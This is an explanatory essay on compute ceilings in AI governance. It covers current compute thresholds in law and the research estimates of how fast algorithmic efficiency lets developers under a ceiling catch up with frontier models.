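# Algorithmic efficiency and how long compute limits can exclude AI developers

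## Compute ceilings and the argument that they weaken with time

A compute ceiling is a limit on how much computing power an AI developer may use to train a model. Some proposals pair such a limit with a plan to merge the leading American AI laboratories into one government project, so that the project stays ahead of all other developers. But algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained per unit of computing power, keeps rising. As developers find better training methods and better data, a model that once took an enormous training run later takes a much smaller one. A fixed ceiling therefore rules out fewer capabilities each year. How quickly it weakens depends on a few quantities that researchers have measured with mixed success, and on who obtains new methods.

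### What compute is and why regulators count it

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer processes data, mostly text, and repeatedly adjusts those numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with decimal points. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

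FLOP measure an amount of work, not a speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare total FLOP to the distance a car has traveled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. About a thousand A100s would need a year at that rate to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice, because no real training run keeps its chips at top speed.

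Compute ceilings can be ambiguous about which operations count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the first large pass over text, and leave out trial runs and later training. The European Union's AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler preferred the narrower count, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, although they accepted that such small additions could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has since taken a much larger share of training compute, so a ceiling on pre-training alone would now leave out a good deal of it.

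AI developers need data, algorithms and chips. Data, algorithms and finished models cost almost nothing to copy, but chips are physical goods that someone has to make and deliver. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing compute on this difference. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of power. Suppliers can refuse to sell someone a chip, inspectors can count chips and operations, and a small number of companies control the key steps of chipmaking. The paper compares chips with uranium, and chips look easier to control in terms of how few companies supply them, because some steps in the chip supply chain have a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

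Compute is also convenient for rule-writers. A developer can estimate a run's training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and will do so anyway because the cost depends on it. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, at rental prices they call optimistic and excluding staff and experiments. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a run used without seeing the developer's code. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Researchers call the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its prediction error "scaling laws".

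A compute rule is also hard to dodge, since a developer who trains with less compute gets a worse model. But Heim and Koessler note that this holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm. It seems fair to assume these stay fixed over a single training run, but they don't over five years. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this, describing efficiency gains as "natural progress rather than active circumvention". That distinction has some value for a regulator deciding whom to inspect, but very little for a government trying to deny others a capability, because they get it either way.

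### Central programs and the developers left outside

A central program is a single government-led project that has absorbed the leading domestic AI laboratories. Its usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, compares one such project with several competing ones. The argument for merging is that laboratories have less reason to neglect safety when they no longer compete, and that one project may be easier to guard against theft than many. But a single project might attract more serious attacks, China might speed up in response, and no rival would remain with the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The paper's tentative best guess is that centralization is probably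 net bad because it concentrates power.

Merging AI laboratories into a central government program can end the race only among the laboratories inside it. Universities, start-ups, cloud companies with chips to rent, and engineers who would rather not work for the government remain outside. If one of these outside developers can train a model as good as the program's, the race starts again. The program's designers therefore have to decide what outsiders may do.

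Forethought suggests that a central project could let private companies fine-tune and sell models close to its best. As a check on any leading developer, the same paper suggests requiring it to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a cap on the training compute used for any model, with an exception for a multinational consortium working on AI safety, according to Pistillo and colleagues. This is close to a central program with a compute ceiling for everyone else. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" and compute caps as separate policy options, without recommending either. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft of a treaty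 for a multinational program.

### Three uses of a compute figure

A rule can use the same compute threshold in quite different ways. The mildest is to impose duties on a developer whose model passes it, such as notifying the government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds should mostly be used this way. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then base the developer's obligations on tests of the model itself.

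Some proposals would make a compute threshold a ceiling by banning training runs above it. Miotti and Wasil suggested an initial ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Pistillo and colleagues collect other proposals that would set the ceiling at 10^26 FLOP or allow exceptions for developers with strong evidence of safety.

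A cap on the number of chips a developer holds limits how fast it can compute, but not the total compute it can put into a training run. A developer with a thousand A100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year at top speed and twice that in two years, so the cap determines how long a run of a given size takes. In other ways, a cap is stricter than a ban on large runs. Developers also use their training chips to run experiments and serve finished models to customers, and a tight cap restricts all of this, whereas a developer under a ban can do as many small runs as it can pay for. Sastry and colleagues describe a variant that physically limits the networking between chips so that nobody can join too many of them into one machine.

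The ban and the chip cap both count as compute ceilings, since both hold outsiders to a maximum. A trigger does not.

### The figures in law in late 2026

The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers kept that figure when they amended the AI Act in 2026, as the European Commission's *Article 51* shows in the consolidated text of 27 July. A general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's category of systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block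 market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The power to restrict access is the closest the Act comes to exclusion, but it is a way to enforce the rules against a particular provider, and passing 10^25 FLOP does not by itself keep a model off the market.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required reports on large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

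Federal policy has moved from counting operations to testing what a model can do, at least for cyberattacks. The order that now covers some of the same ground, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026), has no compute test. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the oversight as voluntary.

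California kept the older approach. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that combined a threshold of 10^26 with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which also uses 10^26. Developers above that threshold must report critical safety incidents, and the largest of them must publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

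All of these laws impose duties, but none excludes anyone. A company may train a model with 10^27 FLOP in Europe or California if it also does the testing and paperwork. Almost all experience with compute figures in AI law therefore comes from figures that trigger duties, and it only partly applies to ceilings.

The European threshold, which critics call outdated, now covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would exceed it in the coming months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, so a threshold that once covered only a few of the largest models now covers many. A compute ceiling has the opposite problem, because it still stops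 every run above the limit while developers can train better and better models below it. Europe's lawmakers foresaw this problem too, since Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason.

### The decay argument

Sastry and colleagues, who broadly favor governing compute, expect progress in hardware and software to "erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms". They suggest such controls may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads.

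For a ceiling written in FLOP, the hardware part of this matters less than one might think. Cheaper chips let more outsiders afford a run at the ceiling, but they don't let anyone go over it. (A cap on the number of chips is another matter, because newer chips do more work each.) The software part is what undermines the ceiling. Applied to a central program, the argument has five premises:

1. The training compute needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold a year.
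2. It falls at the scales that outside developers can reach, and not only in the largest runs.
3. Outside developers can find the improvements themselves, copy them, or borrow them from stronger models.
4. Outside developers keep some training compute under the ceiling.
5. The frontier capability of the day the ceiling begins is the thing its designers wanted to withhold.

If all five hold, the ceiling stops excluding after a time that depends on the gap and the rate. Let G be the gap, meaning the training compute of the best model on the day the ceiling begins divided by the ceiling. Let g be the efficiency rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. An outsider training right at the ceiling matches the old frontier after t years, where g^t = G, or

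t = ln G / ln g.

If the best model was trained with 10^27 FLOP and the ceiling is 10^25, the compute gap G is a factor of 100. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the time t needed for a developer under the ceiling to match that model is about 4.2 years.

The first premise has the most direct evidence, though estimates of the rate differ a lot. The second could be false even if the first is true. Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP by a factor of ten but saves almost nothing in a run of 10^23 FLOP. Measurements on the largest models would show rapid progress, but an outsider under a low ceiling would hardly benefit. The formula should then use a smaller g, and the ceiling would last longer.

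The third premise is mostly about secrecy. Outsiders now learn from published papers, from engineers who change jobs and from open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A central program could close off much of this, and the premise would then depend on how much outsiders can discover unaided. The program would also have to prevent leaks. Sastry and colleagues think the comparison with uranium fails for model weights. Bomb designs are often not enough to build a bomb, but a person who obtains the weights of a finished model does not need to train it, so a ceiling on training compute does not stop them from using it.

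The fourth premise reflects a choice about where to set the ceiling. A ceiling near zero would leave outsiders with almost no compute to use more efficiently. It would also restrict a great deal of ordinary computing, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from such controls. They accept that risky capabilities will therefore become achievable on ungoverned computers, and they propose using the large, governed machines in the meantime to build defenses.

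The fifth premise depends on what the ceiling is for. If it is meant to keep outsiders from a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the danger when they reach it is no smaller because the central program has since built something better. In that case the formula measures the right thing, though it may overstate the ceiling's effect. Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 for biological models, a thousandth of its general threshold, and a ceiling of 10^25 would not have stopped a model of that size even on the day the ceiling took effect. If the aim is only to keep the program ahead, an outsider who reaches the level the program had four years ago has not obviously defeated that aim. Some people would reject the premise altogether. Under the weight-sharing rule that Forethought suggests, a leading developer would deliberately sell its rivals models somewhat behind its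 best, to limit the size of its lead.

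## How algorithmic efficiency is defined and measured

How long a compute ceiling remains effective depends heavily on the efficiency rate g. Researchers cannot observe g directly, so they infer it by comparing models of different sizes and dates. Their central estimates range from under 3 to about 20, and the uncertainty intervals span an even wider range.

### A curve that moves left

Efficiency gains can be measured on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, marked in powers of ten, and capability on the vertical axis. A developer trains models of several sizes with one recipe, meaning a fixed set of algorithms and data. Bigger runs produce better models, so the results form a rising curve. When the developer improves the recipe, every level of capability takes less compute and the curve moves left. The distance it moves is the efficiency gain. If the old recipe needed 9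 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some level and a recipe from two years later needs 10^25, the gain is a factor of nine over two years, or three per year, so g is 3.

A run of 10^25 FLOP with the newer recipe has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, because the old recipe would have needed that much compute to produce an equally good model.

Where the curve is roughly straight, one can write it as

C = k ln F + b,

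where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the slope and b is the quality of the recipe. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. To stay at the same C, ln F can fall by Δb/k, so g = e^(Δb/k). The slope does a lot of work here. If k is small, extra compute buys little capability, so even a modest improvement in the recipe is worth a great deal of compute and g comes out high. Much of the disagreement about g is really a disagreement about k. The equation also assumes that the curve keeps its slope as it moves, although some methods help large runs more than small ones.

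The word "algorithmic" is a bit misleading, because the measured gains also include those from better data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), and suspects that data accounts for most of the gains. In practice, researchers count any improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labor and capital. Because efficiency is measured as a remainder, the estimate also includes any errors in the compute figures.

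Distillation complicates the measurement of efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the BERT model's capability with about 3% of BERT's training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold depends on leaving out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also does not let a developer exceed the capabilities of the model being distilled. Whether to count such gains in g therefore depends on what g is for. Among outside developers, only those who can query a stronger model benefit from them.

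### Fitting a model with a term for time

One way to estimate g is to write down an equation that links performance to compute and date, then find the numbers that fit best. The best-known example is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's date, number of parameters, amount of training data and skill at predicting text. The measure of that skill is called the loss, and lower is better. They began with a standard scaling law:

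L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. E is the loss that no model can get below, and A, B, α and β are constants to estimate. The law does not account for better methods, so the researchers multiplied N and D by productivity factors that grow exponentially over time. One parameter in a 2023 model can then be equivalent to several in a 2012 model.

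The fitted coefficients can be converted into a rate, g. One year of progress multiplies the data term by e^(−β_year), where β_year is the fitted coefficient on time. Using x times as much data multiplies it by x^(−β). The two are equal when x = e^(β_year/β), so a year of progress is equivalent to using e^(β_year/β) times as much data. The same calculation gives a factor for parameters. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, multiplying the two factors gives g.

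The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch AI's older study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, applied the same approach to about a hundred image-recognition models and found progress equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the effect of two advances. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. The 2022 "Chinchilla" finding, about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, was equivalent to 8 to 16 months.

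This method avoids having to pick a particular level of performance, because the fit averages over all of them. But *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that it needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried dozens of versions of their equation and found that these were compatible with a wide range of rates.

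Their figure is now out of date. The data cover only pre-training and stop before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it, giving a rate of roughly 2× to 6× a year and attributing it to a 2024 study. Ho's 2026 survey keeps the central estimate of about 3× but, using updated data, widens the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

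### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The other method needs much less theory. A researcher picks a narrow band of capability and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model in the band that used less training compute than every model before it. The researcher plots these models by date, with compute in powers of ten, and draws a line through them. The slope of the line gives g.

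This comes close to measuring how soon somebody can do the same thing with less compute, which is what someone designing a ceiling wants to know. However, each line tends to rest on a handful of models, so one unusual pair can badly distort it. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and the two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had made different choices about how much compute to spend. Treating the difference as an efficiency gain would imply a fivefold improvement in a month, or 5^12 (about 240 million) in a year. Researchers usually set such cases aside and report the median over many bands. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, which has a median of 16× a year, is also of this type.

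### Estimates on a common scale of capability

Both methods need a measure of capability that works for years, but most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) don't last that long. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a test can't tell them apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale. It assumes that each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the model's score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. The paper fits these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because some models took both easy and hard tests, a model that took only hard tests can be compared with an old one that took only easy tests. Epoch AI now publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

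With this scale in hand, they estimated g in three main ways and got three rather different answers.

The approach they trust most uses the straight-line equation above. They estimated the slope k within families of models that share a recipe but differ in size. Three families had enough data, all generations of Meta's Llama models with four models in each, and their average k was 0.168. They then estimated b for frontier models, excluding those known to be distilled, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. This makes g equal to e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Estimates of g from the individual families are 4×, 5× and 20×, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1× to 50×. They are suspicious of the highest figure, from Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

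The second approach used an ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date across the whole dataset, which gave a rate of 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. The third divided capability into ten overlapping bands and fitted a line through the models that used the least compute in each. This gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

In a variant in the paper's appendix, the researchers took k from the overall relationship between compute and capability across all models instead of from the Llama families. This raises the slope from 0.168 to 0.22 and lowers g from about 6× to 2.7×, with an interval of 1.1× to 6.5×. They expect this version to be biased downward because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so this method attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute. The regression that gave 20× implies a slope of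 about 0.12, so a difference of less than a factor of two in k covers most of the range in the literature.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated efficiency growth from a different measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and reports the length of task that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and his coauthors assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, so that its growth rate is a constant times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and efficiency. They estimated the constant at about 0.45 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so ten times the compute makes the horizon a little under three times as long. They then divided horizon growth by the constant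 and subtracted compute growth, which gave an efficiency gain of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

Their estimate includes some of the benefit of post-training, the stage after the first large pass over text, and it measures something closer to useful work than text prediction is. But the constant is based on only two model families, so its agreement with the 2024 figure is weaker support than it looks. One of those families is the Llama generation that gave the suspiciously high rate of 20× on the other scale.

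Reasoning models brought a sudden jump in efficiency, which doesn't fit a steady annual rate. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimates that early ones improved efficiency roughly 10× on benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems). Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the organization's work, describes the improvement as comparable to the Transformer's on at least some benchmarks. The 10× gain is not an annual rate, because nobody can count on an advance of that size every year, and it may not apply to tasks where long reasoning helps less.

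In his February 2026 survey, Ho gave a best guess of about 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He acknowledges that he might give a different figure on another day. He argues that progress is fast because quite different methods, as well as simple comparisons between models, all point to several-fold annual gains. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after about the same amount of training compute, and from this he derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year. But Ho is also uneasy about his own number. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the differences between their designs don't seem large enough to explain such a gain.

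| Estimate | Basis | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023, equation with a time term | about 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Common scale, slope from Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Same paper | Common scale, regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same paper | Common scale, cheapest models in each band | 10× | 2× to 400× (range of bands) |
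| Same paper | Common scale, one slope from all models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Ho's survey | Personal judgment, all training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Policy writers choose among the estimates in this literature. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3× to 60×. Epoch AI's list of its own work, which runs to September, includes no estimate of the annual rate newer than Ho's.

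The pace of algorithmic progress may also have increased. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The training compute of frontier models has kept growing at about 5× a year since 2020. Better software is a plausible reason for capability to speed up when compute growth did not, and if so, estimates based mostly on older models would be too low. However, part of the rise comes from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which does not reduce the compute needed to train them.

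### Why the figures are unreliable

Every observational estimate requires the training compute of each model, which companies often don't disclose, so outsiders have to guess it. When there are few models, one bad guess can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a model appears to match last year's best model with a third of the compute, which suggests a g of 3. If it actually used two thirds, g is 1.5.

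The common scale helps with saturated benchmarks, but it reduces capability to a single number. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a software engineering test than their overall score predicts, and worse on a test of locating photographs. Two models with the same overall score can therefore differ on the skill a government worries about. Developers may also train for the tests, so Ho, Denain and colleagues compared results on benchmarks that leading companies report with results on ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported set, a difference that was not statistically significant and is small next to annual frontier progress of 0.55 units. Training for the tests probably inflates g somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain a several-fold rate.

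A single g can also hide large differences between skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open-weight models to estimate, for each of six benchmarks, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. They then checked whether newer models exceeded that boundary. It hardly moved on four benchmarks, including GPQA, but kept rising on hard mathematics problems. If this pattern holds more widely, a compute ceiling would weaken much faster for mathematics than for skills that depend on stored knowledge.

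This is some of the best evidence against the very high estimates, but the test is weaker than it sounds because the later comparisons are between consecutive three-month periods. Even at g = 3, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by only about a quarter in three months, a change that is easy to miss.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more serious objection to the statistical approach. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers in the same year have equally good software, but some laboratories have better methods than others, and they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. This can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the effect of their methods to data,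 and the estimate is too low. If good methods let a laboratory get strong results with less data, the equation underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, so the estimate is too high.

Whitfill's evidence for the second case is the exponent β, which describes how much extra data helps. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the experimental value is right, the halving time would be about six years rather than eight months, g would be about 1.1, and a ceiling would hardly decay.

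Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it should not be given too much weight. The 2024 paper attributes the low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset, and the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Still, his simulations show that the method is sensitive to hidden differences in quality. With a true rate of 45% a year for data efficiency, a moderate correlation between hidden quality and dataset size produced estimates of 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation. Taking the slope from families with a fixed recipe, as the Rosetta Stone paper does, avoids much of this problem, but the result then depends entirely on three families of Llama models.

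Post-training is probably the largest gap in the evidence. Developers publish very little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Some newer estimates include post-trained models, but they still mostly reflect pre-training. The main figure for post-training is 3× a year, from Anthropic's safety policy, but Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning. Leaving out post-training compute also distorts the other estimates, because improvements that came from using far more compute on reinforcement learning are then counted as gains in efficiency.

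Whitfill suggests experiments as a solution, since an experimenter can change the algorithm and hold everything else fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports tests of this kind on small models. Several improvements together cut the compute needed by 7.9×, but multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7×. Combining the separately measured gains of individual inventions is therefore a poor way to estimate g. Experiments this small don't show what happens in large runs, and the paper takes its figure for the gain from better data from earlier literature, calling it highly uncertain.

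### The falling price of running a model

Falling AI prices, which news reports often present as evidence of algorithmic progress, are prices for running a finished model, whereas g concerns training one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model read and wrote during a test by the going price, because reasoning models can be cheap per word but expensive per answer. For the models that offered the best scores for the money, the price fell by 5× to 10× a year.

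Some of the price decline comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and his coauthors looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, which left a decline of about 3× a year. The raw price declines varied with the level of performance, from 1.7× a year for the weakest group of models on GPQA to 31× for the strongest.

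The leftover 3× is close to several estimates of g, but it measures something else, and the two can move in opposite directions. A developer can use more training compute to get a model that needs less compute to run, either by training a small model for much longer than usual or by distilling a large model into a small one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that making a model ten times more efficient to run takes roughly ten to a hundred times more training compute. A ceiling on training compute would prevent any outside developer already at the limit from making that trade.

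Tadepalli's paper, from October 2026, also contains the most recent overall figure, about 2.5× a year, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. It is a weighted average of four older estimates. Half the weight goes to the running-cost figure from Gundlach and his coauthors, and the rest is split among pre-training, image recognition and the part of past progress that does not depend on scale. That weighting suits his question of whether AI systems could speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips, but it makes 2.5× a poor substitute for g under a ceiling written in FLOP. Running costs matter under a cap on chips, because an outside developer that needs fewer chips to serve customers can use the others for training.

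## How quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean either how much better methods improve the world's best model, given its developer's compute, or how much less compute a later developer needs to match something an earlier model could do. The catch-up rate measures the second. It is the better choice of g for working out how long a compute ceiling excludes developers, because an outside developer under the ceiling only needs to reproduce an existing model with a smaller run.

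### Why following is easier than leading

The catch-up rate is also easier to measure than progress at the frontier. Researchers can calculate it from the release dates, test scores and estimated training compute of existing models. To measure progress at the frontier, they need to estimate, for example, how good a 2012 model would have been with vastly more compute. Nobody trained such a model, so they have to extrapolate from smaller models trained with the old methods.

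Followers know the goal is reachable, so they can spend heavily on an approach with less fear that it leads nowhere. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) gives this as a possible reason for the recent speed of Chinese laboratories, along with distillation and training aimed at public benchmarks. Followers also often know roughly which approach worked, because somebody published it or because they can study the finished model. They can use the stronger model to write training data or grade a weaker model's answers. A rate measured in today's fairly open industry may therefore be too high for outsiders facing a closed program.

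Frontier progress could also be the faster of the two, because the slope k, the capability gained from extra compute, may be smaller at the frontier. A given improvement in methods there would then be equivalent to a larger increase in compute. Returns to compute diminish steeply when measured by error in predicting text, but it's less clear that they do on practical tasks.

### Scher's estimate

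The most direct estimate of the catch-up rate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released between 2023 and 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few entries he thought were wrong, and kept only the estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely". He measured capability with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The index then averaged ten common tests.

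As in earlier estimates of this type, Scher drew lines through models that used successively less compute. He used a series of minimum scores, five points apart, rather than narrow bands of capability. He calculated a separate annual rate for each one.

| Minimum score | Models on the line | Annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
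| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16× a year, so the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of the slopes, using weights he chose himself. He gave less weight to the lowest scores and none to the three highest, where each line has only two models. This gave 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, or a halving time of two months.

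Most of the difference between 16× and 60× comes from one line, the one for a score of 45. Without it, the weighted mean would be about 25×. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, in February 2025 and ends less than seven months later. Extrapolating such a steep fall in compute to a full year gives an implausibly large number.

The twelve lines are also not fully independent. A model that scores 42 counts toward every minimum up to 40, and five of the lines end on the same day in September 2025, so one wrong compute figure could shift several of them. The data also include few weak early models. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass each of the four lowest minimums, although it was probably not the first to reach a score of 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 several months earlier, but it has no compute estimate. If it used less compute than GPT-4, the lowest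 line starts too high and exaggerates the later savings.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it after 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold reduction. At his higher figure of 60× a year, that reduction should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap. A single pair that he picked partly because both models were efficient for their time is limited evidence, but it shows that rates like these can occur between two real models from one developer.

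Scher's best guess for the catch-up rate over the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. He had previously believed the rate was about 3×, and he acknowledges that he should have known better, because that figure covers only pre-training. An outsider would close a hundredfold compute gap in about 1.5 years at 20× a year, compared with 4.2 years at 3×.

### Objections to the estimate

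One commenter on Scher's post argued that inefficient starting models explained the result. He wrote that developers of models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. Later developers could then match those models with less compute without making much algorithmic progress. On this view, there should be separate catch-up rates for matching Grok or Llama and for matching the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

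Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. He also removed the models on each line one at a time and redrew the line. Even in the lowest result for the score of 45, the compute needed fell more than 1,000-fold a year. The commenter accepted that he had been wrong about what drove the results, but still thought the drop in the mean was large for removing two models.

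Other choices of data changed the median more than this. Using every model with a compute estimate raised it to 70×, and using only the "confident" estimates lowered it to 13×. The weighted mean stayed between 47× and 57× in all three versions. The individual lines are far less stable. Adding Grok 4, whose compute estimate is speculative, gives a rate of more than 10^16 a year for a score of 50, because the line depends entirely on three models released within about two months.

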